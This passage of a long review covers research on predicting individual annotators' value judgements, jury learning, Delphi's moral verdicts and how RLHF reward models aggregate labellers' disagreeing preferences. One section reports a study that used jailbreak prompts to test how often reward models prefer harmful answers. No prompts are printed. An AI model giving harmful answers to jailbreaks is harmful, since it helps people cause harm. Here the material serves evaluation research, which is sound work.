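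The researchers also averaged each model's predictions for all 23 annotators to get a single label per tweet. The model with separate output layers, which was best at predicting individuals, did substantially worse at this than an ordinary BERT model trained on aggregated labels. The average includes predictions for annotators who never labelled anything on the tweet's topic, and those predictions are mostly guesswork.

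### A jury of simulated annotators

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used much less data on each person but included far more people. Its data consisted of 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Most annotators rated about 20 comments, and each comment had five ratings.

The model resembles a film recommender. It combines features of the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to, such as gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. The group features help when an annotator has given few ratings, and the individual features let the model's predictions differ from the group's when the annotator's own ratings do. A film recommender can usually use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but every comment in the test was new, so the model's only information about the comment was its text.

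To get a decision, a moderator fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for instance six women and six men. The system then

1. draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the description,
2. predicts each juror's rating of the comment,
3. averages the ratings within each jury, and
4. takes the median of the 100 averages.

The moderator can see how often the juries reached different verdicts. The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. It can also adjust the jury to the topic, seating more women when a comment is about women's rights.

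The model also predicted group averages well. On 550 sets of ten ratings, its average error was 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, modelling individuals made the combined label worse, but the two studies averaged predictions differently. Gordon and colleagues averaged the predictions for the same ten people whose ratings they were trying to match, while *Learning Moral Diversity* averaged those for all 23 annotators, regardless of who had labelled the tweet. A small panel's average depends a good deal on who is on it, and the standard classifier had no information about that.

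### Calibrating a model with 25 questions

Epstein and colleagues applied personalised prediction to Schwartz's values. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 people in the United States each rate 30 posts for all 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, where each annotation is one person's ratings of one post. The median post had six raters. To save time, raters first marked broad groups of values, then rated only the specific values in those groups.

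The raters had practised on four posts with clear answers and passed a short test, but they still disagreed a lot. One post reported that a powerful solar storm was about to reach Earth. One rater thought the author was being considerate by passing on important news. Another thought of the northern lights and found humility and love of nature in the post. Both had evidently understood the post, but the first was rating the act of posting it and the second was rating the event it described.

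To personalise predictions, the researchers needed questions on which people's answers differ in informative ways. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which makes 570 combinations of post and value. For each combination, the researchers subtracted the average rating from each person's rating to get that person's difference from the group. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns in these differences. For example, people who see more tradition than average in one post might also see more caring in another.

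The 25 strongest patterns accounted for 86% of the variation, but the top 25 would cover at least half in any data, because 51 people can differ from their average in at most 50 independent ways. For each pattern, the researchers chose as a question the combination of post and value that was most extreme in it. One question was how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure, and another was about novelty in the same post. All 1,079 raters answered the 25 questions.

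The prediction model has two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the average ratings of 600 posts that people had agreed on most, so that it could predict a consensus rating for any post. They then trained a random forest for each value, averaging the outputs of 500 decision trees. Each forest used the consensus predictions for a post and one person's 25 answers to predict that person's rating.

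The researchers tested the system on 1,496 posts kept out of training. For each post, they ranked the 19 values once by a person's ratings and once by the system's predictions, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
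| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

The personalised model thus agrees with people considerably more than they agree with one another. The fine-tuned model, which gives everyone the same answer, already had about 70% of this advantage and does about as well as the average of eight or more people. The 25 questions added the remaining 0.04. They helped somewhat more for men and for Republicans, and about equally across ages.

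Fine-tuning may have helped partly by teaching the model which values people tend to find in posts generally. Even in posts that the researchers had not selected for the value in question, ratings averaged above 1.2 for humility and caring but about 0.2 for personal security. A model can therefore correlate somewhat with almost anyone's ratings by rating humility above personal security in every post. GPT-4o without fine-tuning was particularly poor at identifying humility. When the researchers used it to find posts likely to express each of the 19 values, humility was the only one for which people did not rate the selected posts significantly higher than the others.

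Raters strayed furthest from the average on caring and humility, by almost the same amount, and personalisation changed the predictions most for humility, by 0.77 points on average. Yet none of the 25 questions asks about humility, so the forests must have predicted it from answers about other values. They may mostly have learned that some people rate everything generously. Epstein and colleagues take the larger changes on disputed values as a sign of how personalisation improves agreement. But a large change can be in the wrong direction, so an accuracy score for each value is better evidence.

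### Do people see their own values in posts?

For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted how much they saw it in posts. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, both kinds of self-direction, stimulation and both kinds of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. They also found that Republicans were more likely than others to see certain values, including hedonism, humility and concern for nature.

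This supports the view that disagreement reflects raters' viewpoints, because careless errors wouldn't depend on a rater's values. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Someone who tends to choose high numbers on any questionnaire will report holding many values and also find many values in posts, which could produce some of the same pattern. Projection also leaves much of the disagreement unexplained, since the researchers did not find the link for the other 11 values, including humility, caring and universal concern.

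### How near the predictions are to the ceiling

The square-root rule for ratings gives a rough estimate of how much a consensus model could improve. If a single rater's reliability is 0.201, an ideal model of the consensus would correlate with a rater at about $\sqrt{0.201}$ = 0.45. The fine-tuned model's correlation of 0.294 is well above human agreement and well below this ceiling, as the theory predicts for a decent but imperfect model.

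The 0.45 is only approximate, because the rule applies to ratings of one quality across many texts, with independent errors. Epstein and colleagues instead correlated the ranks of 19 values within each post, where many ratings are tied at zero. If a rater gave a post only zeros, the correlation is undefined and the comparison is excluded, even when both raters agreed that the post expressed no values.

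The ceiling also depends on how reliability varies between posts. If reliability were 0.40 for half the posts and 0 for the rest, its average would still be about 0.20, but the ceilings would be 0.63 and 0, for an average of only 0.32.

The ceiling of 0.45 seems too high when checked against the study's own figures. With six raters per post, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of the other five a reliability of about 0.56. One rater should then correlate with that average at $\sqrt{0.201 \times 0.56}$ = 0.33, but the measured correlation was 0.260. If 0.45 is too high by the same proportion, the true ceiling is about 0.35. However, part of the shortfall may come from rounding the average ratings to whole numbers, which an ideal model wouldn't have to do. A ceiling between 0.35 and 0.45 seems reasonable, and the fine-tuned model scores below that range.

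The personalised model has a different and probably higher ceiling, set by how consistently each annotator rates the same post. Nobody in the study rated a post twice, so this ceiling is unknown, and the score of 0.334 could be close to it or far below it.

### A person's earlier labels compared with demographics

Age, gender and ethnicity would be an easier basis for personalisation because many datasets already contain them. Gordon and colleagues tested how much they help in predicting a person's toxicity ratings. The average error was 0.90 points for a standard classifier that gave everyone the same answer, 0.81 for a version of their model that used only group membership, and 0.61 for the full model. Most of the improvement came from individuals' own ratings. The full model's errors were also more even across groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83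 for Asian annotators, and the full model reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

A public competition on learning with disagreement provides a second comparison. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams predicted the spread of labels for each text, the labels of individual annotators, or both. None of the four datasets concerns values, but two, on sarcasm and irony, involve similarly subjective judgments.

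| Task | Annotators | Error of best system | Error of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

For the rating scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's own rating, as a share of the scale. For the other two tasks, it is essentially the share of wrong labels.

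The overall winners, Sorensen and Choi, put as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt. By removing parts of their system, they found that the earlier labels produced large gains on all the datasets, while demographics made almost no difference. Annotators' nationality and ethnicity did help another team, which trained a smaller model. Demographics may therefore help when a system makes little use of earlier labels.

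For irony, only the winning system was significantly better than always giving the most common answer, and not by much. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset had too many annotators. But the sarcasm dataset had more annotators and far fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with about 186 for irony), and systems improved more on it. The nine languages in the irony data, or inconsistent annotators, seem at least as likely to explain the result. The very low errors in the bottom two rows are special cases, because those annotators had written explanations of their labels and the best systems used the explanations as input.

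Predicting individual annotators' labels also worked well for predicting the spread of labels. The three highest-ranked teams predicted each annotator's label and then combined the predictions into soft labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these teams' systems, which used prompts containing ten examples from each annotator. As in jury learning, the systems were given the identities of the annotators who labelled each text.

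Only one very small study has used annotators' earlier labels to predict how they label values. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) used 50 comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices about energy policy. Five computer science students labelled each comment for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT), and also for values. Their agreement on values was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.014. The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to predict each student's value labels.

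| Information about the student in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.217 |
| The student's SEAT labels for the comment | 0.236 |
| The same, plus SEAT labels for 4 similar comments | 0.320 |
| The same, plus SEAT labels for 9 similar comments | 0.351 |
| The same, plus SEAT labels for 14 similar comments | 0.327 |

The examples improved predictions for every student, but the best result was only 0.444. It was for the student who knew the most about value theory and who may have labelled more systematically. Giving the model just one kind of label, such as emotion, did not reliably improve predictions.

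Dobrinoiu and colleagues present this as an alternative to demographics, but they did not test a version with demographics. For the comparison, they rely on earlier studies in which adding demographic information hardly improved predictions. Their method also requires the student to label a comment's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic before the model can predict its values, and by then the student could label the values too with little extra effort.

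### People with few labels

A separate output layer is practical for the Twitter corpus because its annotators labelled over 5,000 tweets each on average. Few datasets have that many labels per annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that in GoEmotions, the emotion dataset Inoshita used, some annotators labelled 4,800 texts and others only 3, which is too few to show much about how a person reads.

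*Beyond Majority Voting* proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree with one another and modelling each group. This needs only anonymous annotator IDs and uses less computing power than a separate model for each person. It works best for people who have labelled enough items to show which group they belong to, so annotators with few labels remain a problem, though a smaller one.

Gordon and colleagues warn that a model that borrows information from similar people may borrow too much and assign a person with unusual views the opinions of the nearest large group. This would do most harm to the small minorities that personalised prediction is meant to represent. Calibration questions address the shortage of answers from each person by asking everybody 25 well-chosen questions. However, Epstein and colleagues chose theirs using 51 people's ratings of 30 posts, and the questions may be less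 informative for other people and other kinds of text.

The main studies have not tested predictions for new people, which is a harder task. Every annotator in the competition's test files also appeared in the training files, which Leonardelli and colleagues list as a limitation. Epstein and colleagues likewise tested their forests on new posts but not on new people. The forests received each person's 25 answers instead of a name, but few people will have given the same 25 answers, so a forest could still learn something about particular individuals. A platform would want predictions for users who had only answered the questions, and the score for these users could be lower than 0.334.

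### What a profile reveals

A system that can predict how someone reads a post stores information about that person. Gordon and colleagues discuss the risk that attackers could recover jurors' private details, such as sexual orientation, from the data behind a jury. Epstein and colleagues consider their method safer because it uses no sensitive attributes.

That is literally true of its inputs, but the answers may reveal more than they seem to. Several of the 25 questions concern posts about Jesus, Palestine or being "ULTRA MAGA". In the study, people's ratings of posts were related to their party and their own values, so someone with the answers could probably guess both fairly well. Epstein and colleagues also warn that advertisers could use value predictions to tailor persuasion to individuals. The 2011 proposal listed marketing and political campaigns among the uses of its focus group,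 but these now look more like risks.

Demographic stereotyping is a related worry. Inferring an individual's opinion from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Jury learning avoids the crudest form of this fallacy by simulating actual annotators and showing how much members of a group differ. But a moderator who reserves two seats for Black jurors is still using ethnicity as a stand-in for experience or opinion. Some groups also have few annotators to draw from. The test data contained only 54 who were Hispanic, male and conservative, and the system rejects a request when it has too few people to fill the seats.

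### When the predicted readers disagree

Accurate predictions for every reader are enough if each reader can get a different result. For example, a platform could rank each user's feed by how much humility that user sees in the posts. Epstein and colleagues worry that such personalized ranking could enclose people in bubbles of their own values, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whose reading counts.

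Content moderation does require that decision, because a comment must either stay up or be removed. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original dataset would have supplied on average. Many said they wanted to include the groups the comments targeted.

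These juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more about those comments (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%). The difference in verdicts can't all be attributed to the choice of jurors, because the juries and the classifier also used different models. A jury with the same make-up as the original dataset would have been a better comparison.

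Even if the choice of jurors caused only part of the difference, somebody has to choose them, and better predictions won't settle whom to choose. A moderator could leave out the people a comment insults or fill the seats with people who share the moderator's views. Formal methods for combining conflicting preferences also need a rule about whose preferences count and how much. Gordon and colleagues recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries so that users can challenge it. They also warn that a company could use a simulated jury to avoid taking a position and then blame the jury for unpopular decisions.

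## Systems trained on moral verdicts and on preferences between answers

The models described so far predict how people read a text. Developers also train systems on what people approve of, either by collecting verdicts on acts or by asking people which of two answers they prefer. People disagree in their verdicts and preferences too, but these systems output a judgement or a reply to a user, so how developers handle the disagreement determines whose view the user gets.

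### Delphi's corpus and accuracy

Delphi, the model that labelled "giving a man a fish" as good, is the best-known system trained on moral verdicts. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained an existing language model on 1.7 million examples of everyday acts, each with a judgement attached (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Most of the examples come from Social Chemistry, a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am".

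The corpus's 1.7 million examples come from far fewer human judgements. Jiang and colleagues turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb into about 1.45 million examples by rewording the acts as statements and questions, with and without their circumstances, and by reversing the rules to create statements that Delphi should reject.

Delphi labels an act as good, discretionary or bad and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a rule of thumb, it outputs yes or no with a phrase.

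| Test | Delphi | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act good, discretionary or bad? | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Is the act bad or not? | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Is the rule of thumb acceptable? | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Do people find the phrase about an act plausible? | 91.2% | |
| Do people find the answer about a rule plausible? | 94.3% | |

The published accuracy of 92.8% is the average of the last two rows. Three people judged each answer and the majority decided. The top two rows show that when Delphi chose among the three categories, about two-thirds of its errors came from confusing "good" and "discretionary", where people would be least likely to agree.

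Some of Delphi's sources avoid disagreement by design. ETHICS leaves out divisive subjects such as capital punishment. In another source, crowdworkers wrote a moral and an immoral act for each story, so each act had a label before anyone judged it. High accuracy on such examples is good evidence that Delphi can predict uncontroversial verdicts, but it reveals little about how Delphi handles acts that divide people.

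In the journal version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) add a comparison with GPT-4, which scored 79.5% without seeing any examples. They conclude that general training doesn't enable language models to fully predict people's moral judgements. That may have been true of GPT-4, but some of Delphi's lead must come from learning the wording and categories used for verdicts in this corpus. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% without examples to 82.8% with 30, although part of that rise comes from a change in scoring. Delphi's method also reached most of its final accuracy with few examples. Training on 0.1% of the corpus, about 1,400 examples, gave 86.9%, and training on the whole corpus gave 93.2%.

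### Verdicts that change with the wording

Delphi's worst mistakes don't resemble human disagreement. It labelled practising drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. The public found many such cases within days of the release, and the institute added disclaimers to the website.

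Errors such as judging that drumming becomes rude at half past twelve come from the model, since no group of annotators holds that view. A test on randomly chosen examples mostly misses these errors because few people would think to write such examples.

To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of all the statements and 6.1% of those about people's wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore have been predictions about how the world is, but users could still read them as moral verdicts.

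Delphi's annotators were mainly educated white Americans. The system labelled eating with one's left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

### Are averaged verdicts ethics?

Some critics objected to the whole project, however accurate the model might become. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, contrast moral questions with a competition to guess an ox's weight. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They argue that moral questions have no such independent answer, so the average merely reflects the opinions of the day. Prejudice against Roma people, for instance, is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and a model trained on crowd verdicts there could learn it.

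Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people believe and doesn't prescribe what they should do. Talat and colleagues reply that an output such as "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever the developers intended. They also think that a society works out its ethics through debate, in which people can challenge a judgement and hold someone responsible for it. No particular person is responsible for Delphi's verdicts, because the crowdworkers judged other cases and have no control over its verdicts on new ones.

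Jiang and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), when they revised their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and say that nobody should use Delphi for advice. The critique had also claimed that a model built from conflicting judgements would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people revise both their intuitions and their general principles until the two fit together.

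They are right that conflicting judgements are a legitimate starting point, but as they acknowledge, Delphi doesn't carry out the revision. The comparison with a survey is less convincing. A survey would report that, say, 60% of Americans consider an act rude, while Delphi outputs only "it's rude". The user can't tell whether the majority is narrow or nearly unanimous, or whose opinion it is. Publishing the percentages would largely fix this, and Jiang and colleagues list it as future work. It would not satisfy the demand for debate and accountability, because better predictions of opinion don't settle who should make moral decisions.

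Averaging could approach a moral truth only if there is one, and Jiang and colleagues take no position on that. Even if there is, averaging would not remove a prejudice that most annotators share, like the students' slant in the earlier example.

Jiang and colleagues accept that shared prejudice is a problem and tried two remedies. They trained Delphi+ on extra judgements of queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. It rejected 0.7% of the rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. They also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules, such as not killing, and looks for the most consistent answer. The hybrid did 3.7% better on a set of morally charged trick queries and 2.0% worse on the original corpus. Some of that loss may be new mistakes, but the score would also fall if the rules corrected a verdict the crowd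 got wrong, because it measures agreement with the crowd.

### How choices between answers train an assistant

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on another kind of approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they

1. show labellers a prompt with two possible answers and ask which is better,
2. train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and
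3. let the assistant write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $u(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Training finds the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. The reward model normally receives the text but not the labeller's identity, so it has to combine everyone's choices into one score per answer.

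Labellers often disagree about which answer is better. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In Anthropic's early work, crowdworkers and the company's own researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. For yes-or-no labels, 73% agreement puts the best possible accuracy against a single labeller between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. InstructGPT's reward model reached about 72%, so it may have been anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

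Anthropic's 2022 dataset of about 169,000 comparisons is still a common test. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a reward model on the half of the data in which labellers chose the more helpful answer, and it predicted 72.6% of their choices. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, reported 61% to 64% on the whole dataset. These lower figures can't be compared directly with the earlier result, because the later test included the half about harmlessness and used a small language model from 2020.

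### Why labellers split

Annotators sometimes disagree about which of two answers is better because both are fine. When Subasic and colleagues tested instructions for rating chatbot replies, annotators could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. The researchers concluded that forcing annotators to compare replies adds noise and lowers agreement, so they switched to a yes-or-no question.

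Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's preferences, circumstances, passing mistakes or instructions. Instructions are a known case in Anthropic's dataset, where half of the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful. The input to a model trained on both halves doesn't show which question a labeller was answering.

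They estimated how much of the variation in scores the text explains. One version of their method gave 89% for the helpfulness comparisons, 77% for the harmlessness comparisons and 53% for the two combined. Another version gave 63%, 53% and 41%, so the values depend heavily on the method, but the combined data came out lowest both times. A good part of the apparent disagreement in the combined data therefore comes from mixing two questions. Developers could remove that part by recording which question each labeller answered.

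A standard reward model cannot represent why labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. A model fitted to this pair alone would score A 0.41 higher than B, because $\ln(0.6/0.4)$ = 0.41. The difference would be the same whether 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, or everyone is nearly indifferent. If the developers then train the assistant to maximize this score, it will give A to everybody, including the 40% who preferred B.

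### Preference learning as a vote

With more than two answers, the result can differ from majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning over people with differing preferences ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others.

Suppose that 60% of labellers rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, for an average of 0.7. Z beats X 40% of the time and never beats Y, for an average of 0.2. Y therefore gets the highest score, even though 60% of labellers prefer X to Y.

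The reason lies in how the scores are fitted. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the order of the scores has to be the order of the average win rates. Fitting the example gives Y a lead of about 0.3 over X, with these predictions:

| Comparison | Labellers' choices | Fitted model |
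|---|---|---|
| X preferred to Y | 60% | 42% |
| X preferred to Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y preferred to Z | 100% | 82% |

The model incorrectly predicts which answer the majority prefers in the most important comparison. More data wouldn't help, because a model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce these three percentages.

Y is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of labellers rank X last. But without Z, X would have beaten Y by 60% to 40%. The answer an assistant learns to give can thus depend on which inferior answers happened to be in the comparisons, and few developers would choose that rule deliberately.

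The Borda count also rewards insincere labelling. If the 60% pretended to rank the answers X, Z, Y, the average win rate of Y would fall to 0.4, and X would win with 0.6. Labellers who understood this could help their favourite by marking down its strongest rival.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to appear, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons, so real reward models tend to follow the Borda count but do not match it exactly. In a small artificial test, the learned scores followed it closely.

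### Strength of preference

Choices between answers also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. If the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and minus 1 point to each of the other 80%, it is worth 1.2 points per student on average. But 80% of the choices are for answers without it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

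Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from choices alone, because the same choices fit many different strengths of preference. But if people's valuations vary independently around the average, and in the same way for every option, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average value.

That exception fits careless mistakes better than it fits differing viewpoints. A tired labeller is about as likely to misjudge one answer as another, so such mistakes tend to cancel out. Poorer students, however, value one kind of answer much more than everyone else does. Whether disagreement comes from error or viewpoint therefore affects both which answer the assistant gives and how accurate the reward model can be.

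### Learning a distribution of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model estimates the mean and width of a bell curve. In the other, it assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training still uses only labellers' choices between pairs of answers. The probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ becomes the probability that a score drawn from $a$'s distribution exceeds one drawn from $b$'s.

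A model of this kind can reproduce all three percentages in the example with X, Y and Z by giving Y a score of 0, Z a score of −1, and X a score of 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The wide spread of X's scores shows that X is the divisive answer. The developers still have to decide how to rank the answers, since X wins if they use the median score and Y wins if they use the low end of the distribution.

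Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, to test ranking answers by the bottom end of their score range. For each prompt, they compared the scores of a safe answer and a harmful one. The table includes the version with fixed scores.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Predicts choices about helpfulness |
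|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer is often helpful to the person who asked for it, so it scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range of scores penalises such answers. The improvement came from this cautious rule, because the model that predicted a range of scores did worse than the standard model when the rule was not used.

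The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them. A cautious rule also suits this problem unusually well, because the low scores came from people judging harm. On a harmless but contested subject, the same rule would favour bland answers that nobody minds, and could let a small group's dislike outweigh a large group's strong approval.

### The values in a preference dataset

None of these methods reveals which values the comparisons involve. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset to find out. They drew up seven categories from articles in philosophy and ethics journals. Five researchers practised together and discussed the categories at length, then separately labelled the same 200 items. Their alpha was 0.85, far above the agreement in most of the value datasets described earlier.

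The high figure is compatible with the low agreement among people who choose between answers. Obi and colleagues labelled what a conversation is about, which is easier than judging which answer is better. They also chose one of seven labels for each conversation, while annotators in other projects had to find any number of values from a list of twenty or more. The long discussions must have raised agreement too, and may have created conventions that outsiders wouldn't share.

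| Category | Share of items | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 0.83 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | 0.63 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | 0.65 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 0.88 |

Obi and colleagues attribute the two low F1 scores to a lack of examples, but justice and rights got the highest score with about half as many examples as either of those categories. Justice and rights was probably easier to detect because conversations about slavery or hitting a dog contain more distinctive words than conversations about feeling better. Nature was likewise the easiest of Schwartz's values to detect.

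They then ran the classifier on all of Anthropic's dataset and on two others. Information and knowledge dominated each one, and justice and rights made up less than 2%. Obi and colleagues worry that assistants trained on such data will handle situations involving rights or empathy poorly. They may be right, but a count of topics is weak evidence for this, because a few thousand clear comparisons about rights could be enough to teach an assistant what labellers want. It is also debatable whether a request for the nearest flu vaccine expresses a value at all.

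The audit also found almost no difference between the answers that labellers chose and those they rejected. Knowledge accounted for 33.8% of the chosen items and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. This does not show that labellers' choices are unrelated to values, because the chosen and rejected items share the whole conversation up to the last answer, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (word fragments) of each. In longer conversations, it would have processed the same text for both items. A better test would label only the final answers.

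Reading the items by hand turned up a conversation in which a user asked how to make society "less beneficial to women" and the labeller chose an answer that went along with the request. A choice only means that one answer seemed better than the other, so the chosen answer to a hostile question may be the less bad of two bad ones. A reward model trained on that pair still learns to score the chosen answer above the alternative.

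### Calibrating predictions to groups of values

Parappan and Henao use value labels to improve predictions. Their method groups annotations instead of modeling individual annotators, so one person's labels can belong to different groups on different texts. The groups can come from the reasons that accompany the labels, from a list of values such as Schwartz's, or from annotators' demographics. The model learns a set of numbers for each group and adds them to its representation of the text.

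They also train the model to be calibrated within each group, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time for every group, not just on average. They measure this with a slope that is 1 for perfect calibration and below 1 for overconfident predictions. The table compares their method with a model trained on majority labels.

| Data | Groups | Score, majority labels | Score, value groups | Slope, majority labels | Slope, value groups |
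|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations (ValuePrism) | Schwartz's ten values | AUC 0.72 | AUC 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Chatbot conversations rated for safety | Demographic | AUC 0.66 | AUC 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Value Imprint's categories | Accuracy 0.61 | Accuracy 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The large gain in the top row is partly due to an easier task. The labels in ValuePrism record whether a particular value supports or opposes an act, and the model with value groups receives the value's group as input. Predicting whether honesty counts against a white lie is easier than predicting a verdict on the lie without knowing which value is meant. GPT-4 generated the labels, so the disagreement in the data is between values, not people.

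The safety ratings are a better test of human disagreement because 60 people rated each conversation. The method beat a model with a separate output for each annotator (0.76 against 0.70), which supports the idea that groups are useful when each person has given few labels. But the groups were demographic, and Parappan and Henao describe them only as stand-ins for values.

On Anthropic's comparisons, the gain was only three points. The value label there describes the conversation and is the same for every labeller, so it can't explain why two people disagree about the same pair of answers. Developers would have to ask labellers for their reasons. An assistant that used groups based on those reasons would also need a way to choose which group's judgement to follow for each request.

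## Whether recognising values makes a system aligned with them

A system could predict every reader's value labels perfectly and still act against those values, like the parking-permit system described earlier that turned down applicants who looked healthy. To show that a system is aligned, one must also argue that it will act on the values it recognises, and that the values it finds in people's words and choices are the ones it ought to act on.

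### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that language models had largely removed a difficulty that alignment writers had expected. Barnett aimed the argument at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

These writers had described the problem of value identification, or how to give a machine a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky illustrated it with someone who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a building. A genie that grants the wish literally might throw her out of the building, because the wish leaves out her health and everything else the person cares about. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

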